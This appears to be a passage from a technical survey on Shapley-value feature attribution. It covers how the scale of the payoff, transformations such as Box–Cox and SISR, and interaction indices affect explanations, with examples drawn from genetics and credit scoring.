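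−(n/2) ln[ RSS(λ)/n ] + (λ − 1) Σ ln y

The best λ maximizes the expression. The second term corrects for the change of units. Without it, an analyst with data between 0 and 1 could make the residuals as small as they liked by choosing a very large power, which squeezes the values together.

One of their examples was 27 tests of how many loading cycles a wool yarn survived under different conditions. On the original scale, the model needed curved terms and interactions. The estimated power was −0.06, close to 0, which corresponds to the logarithm, and on the log scale three straight-line effects were enough. The family suits coalition payoffs less well because it requires positive data, while the empty coalition has payoff 0 and a SHAP payoff can be negative. The analyst would have to add a constant first, and the estimated power would depend on that constant.

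### Transformations without a formula

Joseph Kruskal's 1965 method for analyzing factorial experiments assumes no formula for the transformation. It estimates the effects and an arbitrary non-decreasing transformation together. For any trial set of effects, isotonic regression gives the best transformation, so the program only has to adjust the effects until the misfit stops falling. In 1976 Jan de Leeuw, Forrest Young and Yoshio Takane published ADDALS, which alternates between least squares for the effects and isotonic regression for the transformation. SISR applies essentially the same loop to coalitions, and adds the Shapley weights, the condition T(0) = 0 and the limit on the number of features.

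Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman's alternating conditional expectations (ACE, 1985) also transforms the predictors. When each feature is either absent or present, each predictor's transformation reduces to a single coefficient, so ACE differs from SISR mainly in how it estimates T. Robert Tibshirani's additivity and variance stabilisation (AVAS, 1988) estimates T in a third way.

| Method | Step for the effects | Step for T | What stops everything shrinking to 0 |
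|---|---|---|---|
| Box–Cox | Least squares at each trial power | Pick the power with the highest likelihood | The correction term in the likelihood |
| Kruskal | Gradient steps | Isotonic regression | Dividing the misfit by the total variation |
| ACE | Average what the other predictors leave unexplained | Smooth the fitted sums against the response | Fixing the variance of T at 1 |
| AVAS | As in ACE | Stretch the scale where errors are small, compress it where they are large | Fixing the variance of T at 1 |
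| SISR | Weighted gradient steps, keeping the s largest | Isotonic regression | Fixing the length of γ at 1 |

Noise in the payoffs is known to distort the transformation T that ACE estimates, and it probably distorts SISR's estimate too. This can happen even when the payoffs are sums of contributions plus noise, so that no transformation is needed. The highest observed payoffs tend to have positive noise, so the sums behind them are on average lower than the payoffs. A curve that averages the sums at each payoff therefore flattens near the top. ACE does this averaging with a smoother and SISR with isotonic regression. The distortion does little harm when payoffs are nearly free of noise, but it may do more when they are estimated from a few random samples.

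AVAS was Tibshirani's response to such problems. It estimates the variance V(u) of the transformed responses at each fitted sum u, then applies the function ∫ du/√V(u), which always increases because V is positive. The method assumes that the errors have constant variance on the correct scale. That assumption is doubtful for coalition payoffs, because much of the scatter around an additive fit comes from interactions rather than measurement error.

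Like Box and Cox's model, SISR's assumes Gaussian noise on the transformed scale, but SISR omits their correction term. Including it would let the likelihood grow without limit, because a free-form T can be made arbitrarily steep at each observed payoff. SISR therefore minimises squared error under a fixed scale, as Kruskal did, so its estimate is not the maximum-likelihood estimate for its own model.

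### Global epistasis in genetics

Genetics has produced the most evidence on how these ideas work on real data. A genotype can be treated as a coalition of mutations, and the measured trait, such as growth rate or binding strength, as its payoff. Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which others are present. Ronald Fisher suspected that some epistasis was what he called "metrical bias" (recounted in Carlson, Andrews and Simons, 2025, *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics*). Geneticists now call this part global epistasis. The mutations' effects add on a hidden scale, and a curve g converts the total into the measured trait. In SISR's notation, g is T⁻¹. Specific epistasis is whatever interaction remains on the hidden scale.

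*Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (Sailer and Harms, 2017) estimates the curve in a single pass. Sailer and Harms averaged each mutation's effect over all genetic backgrounds, which gives its Banzhaf value, and summed these averages to predict each genotype's trait. They then fitted a Box–Cox-type power curve to the measured traits as a function of the predictions, used it to straighten the data, and measured the remaining interactions. In a simulation with a known curve and known interactions, the estimated interaction coefficients matched the true ones with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.24 without the correction.

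They applied the method to seven published datasets in which others had reported interactions among three or more mutations. Five had curved scales, but these high-order interactions remained in all seven after correction. The remaining interactions accounted for 12.7% of the variation on average and for 31% in one dataset on the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. The correction mattered most for β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Two large pairwise interactions, which the original study had considered important for the enzyme's evolution, almost disappeared, and six of the 27 interaction coefficients changed sign.

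The β-lactamase case is unusual because the source of the distortion is known. The original researchers had ranked the variants by the antibiotic dose needed to stop growth, then assigned them fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. The payoff was therefore on an artificial scale, and the fitted curve recovered its exponential shape. Even so, the average effects of single mutations were highly correlated before and after the correction in every dataset. The correction mainly changed the interactions, which suggests that attributions to single features may often be less sensitive to scale than interaction terms are.

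*Inferring the shape of global epistasis* (Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin, 2018) uses monotone splines, flexible increasing curves built from simple pieces. Unlike a power curve, these can level off at both ends. The paper estimates the curve and the mutation effects jointly by maximum likelihood, and reports strong curvature in all three proteins studied. Its model places the noise on the measured trait, so it needs no correction for a change of units.

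Sailer and Harms warn that a more complicated curve attributes more of the variation to scale and less to interaction, and that a sufficiently complicated one would attribute it all to scale. They recommend the simplest curve that fits, chosen with tools such as the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. SISR's T has no such penalty. Another safeguard is to fit the curve and the interactions together in one model. *MoCHI*, a neural-network program, does this by combining a sum of S-shaped curves with pairwise interactions. It has been fitted, for example, to 3,072 variants of a segment of the human FAS gene.

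### The dispute over what the curve removes

Park, Metzger and Thornton, in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024), reanalysed 20 protein datasets with an S-shaped curve that has only two free parameters, its lower and upper limits. The table gives the median share of variance that each model predicted in variants left out of the fit:

| Model | Without the curve | With the curve |
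|---|---|---|
| Single effects only | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Adding pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Adding triples | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On these figures, the curve explains about four-fifths of the variation that single effects miss. Park and colleagues also checked whether the curve could hide real interactions. When they simulated data with only three-way interactions under an S-shaped curve, models with single and pairwise effects explained none of the variation, as they should. Adding a curve to the model made no difference when the simulated data had interactions but no curve.

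Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, responded to a preprint of this work with a simulation in which 12 mutations had additive effects and only four pairwise interactions, with no distortion of the scale. A plot of the simulated traits against the additive predictions still showed a clear bend, which an analyst could easily mistake for a measurement limit. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, had already shown that widespread specific interactions can produce the same smooth patterns as a hidden scale.

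The two sides interpret one of the datasets, which covers the binding of 65,536 variants of the antibody CR9114 to influenza B, in opposite ways. The curve raises the share of variance that single effects explain from 1% to 97%. But 99.9% of the variants sit at the lower limit of the measurements, so only about 65 variants show any gradation. Park and colleagues attribute this to a floor, below which differences in binding don't show. Dupic and colleagues think that binding requires several mutations together, and that the curve hides this genuine high-order interaction by assigning unphysically weak binding strengths to all the other variants. Measurements at the floor cannot show which interpretation is right, and the excellent fit is not much help either.

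The same ambiguity can arise in SISR. For example, the product of independent features with mean 0 gives a payoff that is 0 until every feature is present. Because She's paper lets tied coalitions take different transformed values, any non-negative γ fits this payoff with no error, so a pure interaction among all the features looks like a sum of separate contributions.

Dupic and colleagues object most strongly to transforming measurements that already have a natural scale. The CR9114 data are binding free energies, and there is some physical reason to expect effects on free energy to add. Even on this scale, effects may interact substantially. In *Epistasis in a Fitness Landscape Defined by Antibody-Antigen Binding Free Energy* (2019), Adams, Kinney and colleagues attributed 62% of the variability in another antibody's binding to additive effects and 25–35% to epistasis. Before transforming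 data, Dupic and colleagues recommend checking whether the data should add, whether they lie within the instrument's range, whether a few specific interactions explain the nonlinearity, and whether the transformation really produces a simpler model. Three of these checks apply easily to feature attribution, and the other, the instrument's range, roughly corresponds to the limits of a bounded payoff such as R².

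In their *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”*, Park and colleagues still maintain that high-order epistasis is negligible in all 20 datasets. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as negligible, since Dupic and colleagues point out that interactions can add little to the explained variance and still determine which evolutionary paths are open. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) says the relative importance of the two kinds of epistasis is a matter of "intense debate". For one antibody, *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* reports that a model with specific interactions and a model with a global curve both fit well.

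Carlson and colleagues test for interactions without estimating the curve g. If effects add on a single hidden scale and g is increasing, mutations must keep the same ranking in every genetic background. The test compares a mutation's rank on its own with its rank alongside a second mutation, and uses resampled data to judge whether the shift is larger than noise would produce. In Fos and Jun, two proteins that bind to each other, most of the flagged pairs of positions were in physical contact, which is independent evidence that the interactions were real. Such evidence is rarely available in feature attribution. The test did worse on GB1, a protein whose measured binding depends on two hidden quantities, fold stability and binding strength. It flagged many interactions that were probably spurious, because no single increasing curve can represent two hidden scales.

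### Rankings that use only the order of payoffs

An analyst who wants only a ranking of the features can also do without T. Social choice theorists have developed rules that rank individuals based on a ranking of the groups they belong to. The best-known is lexicographic excellence, or lex-cel, which Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti proposed in 2019. It groups coalitions with equal payoffs into classes, orders the classes from best to worst, and counts how many coalitions in each class contain a given feature. Of two features, the one with the higher count in the best class ranks higher. If they tie, lex-cel compares their counts in the next class, and so on.

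Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby (2025), in *Social ranking for feature selection*, apply it to a three-feature game from Fryer and colleagues. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable and redundant, while feature 1 is useless alone but necessary for the best result. With the empty coalition shifted to 0, the counts are:

| Payoff | Coalitions | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
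| 7 | {2}, {3}, {2, 3} | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | ∅, {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 has the highest count in the top class, so lex-cel ranks it first, and features 2 and 3 tie in every class. The Shapley values are (2, 4, 4), which puts feature 1 last. Squaring the payoffs changes the Shapley values to (34, 33, 33) and moves feature 1 to first place, but does not change the table of counts. An increasing T never changes the lex-cel ranking, because it preserves the classes and their order.

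Gourvès and colleagues, drawing on *Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024), state that lex-cel is the only ranking rule with four properties. Symmetric features tie. A feature that is never a worse addition than another, and sometimes a better one, ranks higher. Coalition sizes do not matter. Once one feature ranks strictly above another, splitting up the worst class of coalitions cannot reverse their order. The second property implies that if a payoff is T-additive, lex-cel ranks the features in order of their γⱼ, because the feature with the larger γⱼ is always the better addition.

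The last two properties are open to debate. An analyst who wants a small model may care about coalition size, and the L⁽¹⁾ rule allows for this by comparing small coalitions before large ones within each class. Other order-only rules give different results. The ceteris paribus majority rule compares two features by adding each to the same coalitions and counting how often each does better. In this game, all three features tie under that rule. Ignoring the scale therefore does not produce a unique ranking, because the choice of rule can affect the ranking, as the choice of scale did.

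For payoffs that never fall when a feature joins, such as R², lex-cel usually has a simple form. Gourvès and colleagues show that if removing different features from the full model leaves different payoffs, lex-cel ranks the features by how much the payoff falls when each is removed. This is because the best coalition with feature i but without j is the full set minus j. If that coalition has a higher payoff than the full set minus i, feature i appears more often than j in the first class where their counts differ. The ranking then requires only d payoffs, one per feature, instead of 2ᵈ.

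This shortcut also exposes a weakness in lex-cel. If the two best features are near-copies of each other, removing either barely lowers the payoff, so both may rank below a weak feature that has no substitute. In the three-feature game, lex-cel's top-ranked feature has a payoff of 0 on its own, whereas features 2 and 3 each reach 7. An analyst who keeps two features gets a payoff of 10 from the top pair under lex-cel, but 7 from the top pair under the Shapley value, {2, 3}. Which ranking is better depends on how many features the analyst will keep. Lex-cel also ignores the size of differences, so a gap of 0.0001 between two of the best coalitions can decide the order, even if the gap is only sampling error.

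Gourvès and colleagues have tried lex-cel for feature selection on public datasets. Their payoff measures how little a model's predictions change when random noise replaces the features outside the coalition. Exact lex-cel took less computing time than SHAP on seven of the eight datasets for which they report times, and nearly twice as long on the eighth, a cervical cancer dataset with 15 features. The leave-one-out shortcut was far faster than SHAP on all eight.

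Few of the other methods have been applied to feature attribution. SISR applies Kruskal's approach there, and Wang and colleagues have fitted a monotone neural network to a related problem in which the players are training examples. No published work seems to apply Tukey's test, ACE, AVAS or the geneticists' rank test to Shapley payoffs. The rank test would be especially useful because it could show, before anyone tries to estimate T, that no increasing T will make the payoffs additive.

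## The case for leaving the payoff alone and reporting interactions

Other researchers treat non-additivity as a fact about the model and see no reason to correct the scale. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a sentiment classifier reads "Her acting never fails to impress", and methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive on its own. The classifier responds to the combination, so an analyst who wants to know how it handles negation needs a score for the pair. On this view, the analyst should leave the payoff as it is and report interactions as well as single-feature contributions.

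### Dividing a payoff into dividends

The basic unit is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of a coalition's payoff that the smaller coalitions inside it do not account for:

m(S) = v(S) − Σ m(R)

The sum runs over all non-empty proper subsets R of the coalition S. A single feature's dividend is its stand-alone payoff, and a pair's dividend is its payoff minus the two stand-alone payoffs. The dividends are also the weights on the elementary payoffs in the proof of Shapley's theorem. They require no assumption about the payoff, because they contain exactly the same information as the payoff itself.

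For the taxi passengers, whose shared ride costs as much as the highest single fare, the dividends are:

| Coalition | Payoff | Dividend | Dividend per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {2} | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| {3} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| {1, 2} | 7 | −3 | −1.5 |
| {1, 3} | 10 | −3 | −1.5 |
| {2, 3} | 10 | −7 | −3.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The −3 for passengers 1 and 2 is the cost of the first leg, which each would pay riding alone but they pay only once when they share. The three single fares include that leg three times in total and the three pair dividends subtract it three times, so the dividend for all three passengers adds it back once.

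The last column leads to the Shapley values. As Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, explain, the Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the coalition's members:

φᵢ = Σ m(S) / |S|

The sum runs over all coalitions that contain i. Passenger 1 gets 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 1, and the same sum gives 3 for passenger 2 and 6 for passenger 3. An unequal split would also distribute the whole fare, as long as the shares of each dividend add up to 1, so efficiency alone gives no reason to prefer the equal split.

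### Different models with the same Shapley values

Each Shapley value sums a feature's shares of the dividends, so it doesn't show which dividends those shares came from. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, whose features are independent with mean 0. At the point (1, 1, 1), both models output 3 and all three features have a Shapley value of 1. But in the second model, features 2 and 3 have no dividends of their own, only a joint dividend of 2. Raising x₂ by 1 from that point adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's.

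Dividends can also cancel. In another of their examples, a model scores university applicants by g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. Applicants need a score above 0 to get in. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. Her Shapley values for gender and department are both 0, because each feature's dividend of 1 cancels with its half of the pair's dividend of −2. An auditor looking only at the Shapley values would miss the discrimination.

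Kumar and colleagues' 2020 critique made a broader objection, using a model that multiplies independent features with mean 0. The features all get the same Shapley value because only the full coalition has a nonzero dividend. They argue that these equal values are no more useful for finding which change would move the prediction most than an equal split would be for a linear model. Suppose three features have the values 1, 2 and 10. Their product is 20, so each gets a Shapley value of about 6.67. Raising the first feature by 1 adds 20 to the output, but raising the third by 1 adds only 2.

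Reporting the dividends answers part of this objection. A single dividend of 20 for all three features shows that none of them contributes anything without the other two, which three equal Shapley values don't show. The dividend still doesn't show which feature to change, because payoffs compare knowing a feature's value with not knowing it, rather than its current value with a slightly higher one. The same critique gives an example with one feature, where the model is 2 − (x − 1)² and x has a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the Shapley value is 2, which might encourage someone to raise x, but any change would lower the output. A payoff with one feature is always additive, so neither reporting interactions nor changing the scale could help.

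### Shapley residuals

Ten features produce 1,023 dividends, so an analyst may prefer one warning per feature. Shapley residuals provide this by measuring how far a feature's marginal contributions are from those in an additive payoff.

The calculation places each coalition at a corner of a d-dimensional cube, so that each edge represents one feature joining a coalition. For feature i, the analyst labels each edge where i joins with its marginal contribution and every other edge with 0. The analyst then finds the payoff function vᵢ, with vᵢ(∅) = 0, whose marginal contributions best fit these labels by least squares. The value of vᵢ for the full coalition is the Shapley value of feature i. The errors of the fit, one per edge, form the residual for feature i. If feature i adds the same amount to every coalition, its residual is 0. All the residuals are 0 exactly when the payoff is additive.

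In one test, Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. For one instance, the payoffs before shifting were:

| Known features | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.01 |

The light level raises the probability by 0.16 when the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 when the hour is known. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.04, which makes the feature look unimportant. With two features, the length of each residual is half the size of the pair's dividend, so here it is 0.20, five times the size of the Shapley value. No increasing transformation can remove this interaction, because the same feature raises one payoff and lowers another.

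Residuals can also show which features interact. In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, features 2 and 3 have nonzero residuals that sum to 0, which means they interact only with each other.

However, a nonzero residual can reflect the data instead of the model, so the claim that non-additivity is information about the model needs a qualification. With interventional removal, which ignores correlations between features, a feature that enters the model as a separate term has a residual of 0, but with conditional removal, correlated data can produce a residual even for a linear model. For example, if the two features in the model x₁ + 3x₂ have a positive correlation α, both of their residuals at the point (1, 1) have length 2α under conditional removal.

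The exact calculation needs every coalition, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. No one had yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions, and Kumar and colleagues warn that practitioners may find residuals hard to interpret.

### Interaction indices and how they differ

Interaction indices usually cover only groups up to a size that people can read. For a pair, the dividend describes what happens when no other feature is present. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages over the other features too:

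I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket is the change in feature i's marginal contribution when j is present. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) interprets a positive index as complementarity and a negative one as redundancy. For taxi passengers 1 and 2, the second bracket is −3 without passenger 3 and 0 with passenger 3, who would pay for the whole road anyway, so the index is the average of the two, −1.5.

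Adding these indices to the Shapley values would count interactions twice, because the Shapley values already include a share of every interaction. In the taxi example, the three pairwise indices add up to −8.5, so the combined total would be 1.5 instead of 10. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) corrects for this with n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group. For n = 2, half of each pairwise index is subtracted from both members. The passengers then get 2.5, 6.5 and 9.5, which sum to 18.5, and the pairs bring the total back to 10. Larger values of n repeat the correction with other coefficients. At n = 1 the method gives the Shapley values, and at n = d it gives the dividends.

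*Faith-Shap* instead extends the least-squares view of the Shapley value. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) keep the Shapley weights and the two end constraints but let the approximation include a term for every group of up to ℓ features. They prove that this is the only index from such a fit that satisfies the group versions of Shapley's axioms. A third index, Shapley–Taylor, gives every group below the maximum size its dividend and assigns everything else to the largest groups.

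Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a task for 11 people. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses p units through poor cooperation, but one person working alone achieves nothing. With p = 0.1, the full team's payoff is 5.5. The formulas then give:

| Index, for groups of up to two | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.10 |
| Faith-SHAP | 0.95 | −0.09 |

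All three rows distribute the full 5.5 units among 11 people and 55 pairs, but pairs help in one row, hurt in another and make no difference in the third. Tsai and colleagues prefer the last row because it nearly recovers the 1 and −0.1 they used to build the example. That is a good reason if the explanation should predict most coalitions' payoffs. The 0 in the middle row is more accurate for what a person can do alone.

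Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of terms with at most n features each, all three indices of order n recover the same terms exactly, provided that the payoff uses interventional removal or the features are independent. The indices disagree only when there are interactions among more than n features, because each index assigns those interactions to smaller groups differently. In the 11-person task, the rule that one person alone achieves nothing creates interactions of every size.

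A model with many interactions may still be easy to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high-order interactions in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples. An analyst can explain such a prediction by showing those examples, without any decomposition.

### Interactions among hundreds of inputs

The direct formula for Faith-SHAP needs about dˡ × 2ᵈ operations for groups of up to l features, according to *TT-FSI* (2026). For pairs among 20 features, that is about 400 million operations. Before 2025, general-purpose methods for computing interactions stopped at about 20 features, while a page of text can have several hundred words.

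SPEX, which Kang and colleagues tested on text, handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few inputs. It masks selected sets of words and records how the model's output changes. The masks follow an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover a message from a noisy signal. Here the message is the list of words in an important interaction. With the paper's settings, 1,000 words need roughly 38,000 masked texts, compared with 499,500 possible pairs of words before counting larger interactions.

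SPEX uses a Fourier transform instead of estimating dividends. The transform describes each group by comparing the outputs when an even or an odd number of its members are masked. Kang and colleagues chose it because noise had made an earlier method based on dividends fail. The dividend of a group of ten adds and subtracts 1,024 payoffs, so independent errors in those payoffs would make the dividend's error 32 times as large as the error in a single payoff.

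On three language datasets, SPEX predicted the model's output for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods without interactions. The interactions it found also matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary in one of the datasets, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) considers this match weak evidence that people can understand the results, since the annotators marked individual sentences, not combinations of them. It also notes that researchers still find complex interactions between words hard to interpret.

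*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which fits an ensemble of decision trees to a sample of payoffs and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. A second step can estimate the interactions in the part of the payoffs that the trees don't fit. Across 54 datasets, the method had lower errors than the previous best estimators, and it works with thousands of features.

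The second step is less reliable for larger groups. The bound on its variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of sampled coalitions, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the group. With 100 features, triples therefore need about 100 times as many samples as pairs for the same bound. Thies and colleagues recommend the step mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the reported interactions are often those of the substitute trees, which may differ from the original model's.

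If the model itself consists of trees, the analyst doesn't need a substitute. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) calculates pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times faster than the standard TreeSHAP program on an ordinary processor, and interactions among more than two features up to 1,200 times faster than an earlier specialised method. Interactions are useful even to an analyst who wants only the Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the KernelSHAP regression to estimate those values more accurately.

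### Interactions that disappear on another scale

She objects to reporting interactions because the indices are not unique, they take a lot of computation, and a long list of them can cause "information overload". Advances in 2025 and 2026 have made the computation less of a problem, and SISR itself has a practical limit of about 25 features without sampling. The lack of uniqueness affects the shortened reports, but the dividends are unique for any given payoff.

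Her more serious objection is that some interactions may come from something other than the model, such as noise. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with artificial functions that contain a single interaction of known size. Small samples produced spurious interactions among fewer features than the true one involved. When the true interaction involved three features, the spurious ones disappeared with more data. When it involved seven, Bordt and von Luxburg could detect it reliably but not estimate it precisely.

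The scale of the payoff can also create interactions. Suppose v(S) is the product of (1 + βⱼ) over the features in S, minus 1, with β = (1, 2). The pair's payoff is then 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

| Coalition | v | Dividend | ln(1 + v) | Dividend after the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| {1, 2} | 5 | 2 | 1.79 | 0 |

On the original scale, the pair's dividend of 2 adds 1 to each feature's Shapley value, giving (2, 3). After the logarithm, the features no longer interact. An analyst who prefers the log scale would regard the dividend of 2 as a product of the original scale. The relative importance of the two features hardly changes, from 40% and 60% to 39% and 61%.

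The interaction may still matter to someone who works in the original units. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, one risk factor doubles that rate and another triples it. If v counts the extra cases per 1,000 people, the payoffs are 1, 2 and 5, as in the table. Removing the first factor prevents 3 cases per 1,000 among people who also have the second, but only 1 per 1,000 among those who don't. A health service with a limited budget should know this. On the logarithmic scale the factor contributes 0.69 in both groups, so someone who saw only those contributions might conclude that it doesn't matter which group is treated first.

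If the analyst also reports the transformation, anyone can convert 0.69 + 1.10 back into 5 extra cases, so the information is not lost. But few readers of a bar chart are likely to do that calculation, and the percentages alone don't allow it. She's argument is more convincing when the original units have no meaning of their own, as with the artificial fitness scale for β-lactamase. Cases of a disease are different, because people need to know how many there will be.

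## The case for choosing the scale to fit the question

A health service that counts cases and a researcher who compares risk factors on a log scale can both be right, because they are asking different questions. Some researchers extend this reasoning to every attribution. They argue that a model has no single correct explanation, since its probability, its log-odds and the yes-or-no decision that follows from them are different quantities, each with its own Shapley values. They recommend that the analyst choose the quantity that fits the question and name it in advance. The SHAP software tutorial *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* takes a similar position, saying that log-odds suit questions about evidence but that which units matter depends on the situation.

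The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and one of 0.98 has log-odds of about 4.

### One applicant on three scales

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived formulas for all three scales in a two-feature model. Suppose a bank uses such a model to predict whether loan applicants will repay. An applicant's log-odds of repaying are η = β₀ + x₁ + x₂, and the bank approves the loan if η is at least 0, or equivalently if the probability of repaying is at least 0.5. The features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Each coalition's payoff is the expected outcome given the features in it.

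On the log-odds scale this payoff is additive, and the Shapley values are simply x₁ and x₂. For the other two scales the payoffs, before shifting, are:

v(∅) = Φ( β₀ / √(λ + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

v({1}) = Φ( (β₀ + x₁) / √(λ + σ₂²) )

v({2}) = Φ( (β₀ + x₂) / √(λ + σ₁²) )

v({1, 2}) = Φ( (β₀ + x₁ + x₂) / √λ )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the probability, λ is 8/π, or about 2.55, which makes Φ closely approximate the logistic curve. (In a probit model, which uses Φ instead of the logistic curve, λ is 1 and the formulas are exact.) For the decision, λ is 0, and the last payoff is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

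The standard deviations of the unknown features appear in these formulas but not in the log-odds payoff. Their effect is easiest to see in numbers. Let β₀ = 1, σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 1, and take an applicant with x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 0.3:

| | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff, no features known | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Payoff, feature 1 known | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Payoff, feature 2 known | 1.3 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
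| Payoff, both known | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Feature 1 lowers the log-odds but raises the probability, and its attribution for the decision is larger than feature 2's. These values are all correct. Feature 1 varies a lot between applicants, so before the bank knows its value, there is a real chance that it is low enough for the application to be rejected. Learning that it is only slightly below average removes that risk. Kumar and Chandran separate two effects of knowing a feature, the change in the expected log-odds and the reduction in uncertainty about them. The log-odds attribution includes only the first effect, while the probability and decision attributions include both.

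The columns also have different baselines. The average probability of repaying in this example is 0.64, but the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.73. The total divided among the features is therefore measured from a different reference point on each scale.

To find out how often the scales disagree, Kumar and Chandran simulated a million applicants for each of several settings. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the share of applicants for whom two scales gave conflicting signs or a different top feature was:

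| Scales compared | Sign, average η = 0 | Sign, average η = 1 | Top feature, average η = 0 | Top feature, average η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 6.5% | 10.7% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Probability and decision | 17.5% | 16.8% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Log-odds and decision | 21.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% | 10.8% |

The spread of the predictions largely determines which scales agree. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01 and an average η of 0, the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of predictions, and log-odds and probability never disagreed. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so the probability nearly equals the decision, and their signs differed for only 0.3% of applicants. Real models lie between these extremes, and an analyst can roughly gauge the risk of disagreement from the spread of the predicted log-odds.

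The scale had less effect on overall importance, which Kumar and Chandran measured by summing each feature's absolute Shapley values over all applicants. When feature 1 was five times as important as feature 2 on the log-odds scale, it was 6.4 times as important on the probability scale. The order of the features never changed, but a change was unlikely because the starting ratios were 2 and 5.

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) plotted attributions for a real model's log-odds and for its probability, and the most important features came in a different order in the two plots. They calculated the probability attributions from the log-odds attributions. Their method compares a person with many reference people, one at a time, and multiplies all the log-odds attributions in each comparison by the same positive number, the difference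 in probability divided by the difference in log-odds.

Converting a single comparison this way preserves the ranking of its features, but the ranking can change when several comparisons are averaged. Suppose a person has log-odds of 0. Against a reference person at −6, feature 1 contributes all 6 units. Against another at −2, feature 1 contributes −1 and feature 2 contributes 3. On average, feature 1 contributes more in log-odds (2.5 versus 1.5), but feature 2 contributes more in probability (0.29 versus 0.15). The first comparison loses most of its influence because moving from −6 to −2 in log-odds raises the probability by only 0.12.

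### Averaging before or after the transformation

The columns in the table rank the coalitions differently, even though probability is an increasing function of log-odds. Learning feature 1 lowers the log-odds payoff from 1.0 to 0.8 but raises the probability payoff from 0.64 to 0.66, so no increasing function maps one payoff to the other. The columns are therefore not one payoff on different scales, and a learned transformation such as SISR's could not turn one into another.

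This happens because a coalition's payoff usually averages over the values of the absent features, and averaging transformed numbers is not the same as transforming their average. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give a small example in which the known features leave two equally likely possibilities, with log-odds of 0 and 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.5 and 0.98, average 0.74, which has log-odds of only 1.05.

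A classifier therefore has at least three payoffs that an analyst could reasonably use:

| Payoff of a coalition | In the example |
|---|---|
| Average of the log-odds | 2 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.74 |
| Log-odds of the average probability | 1.05 |

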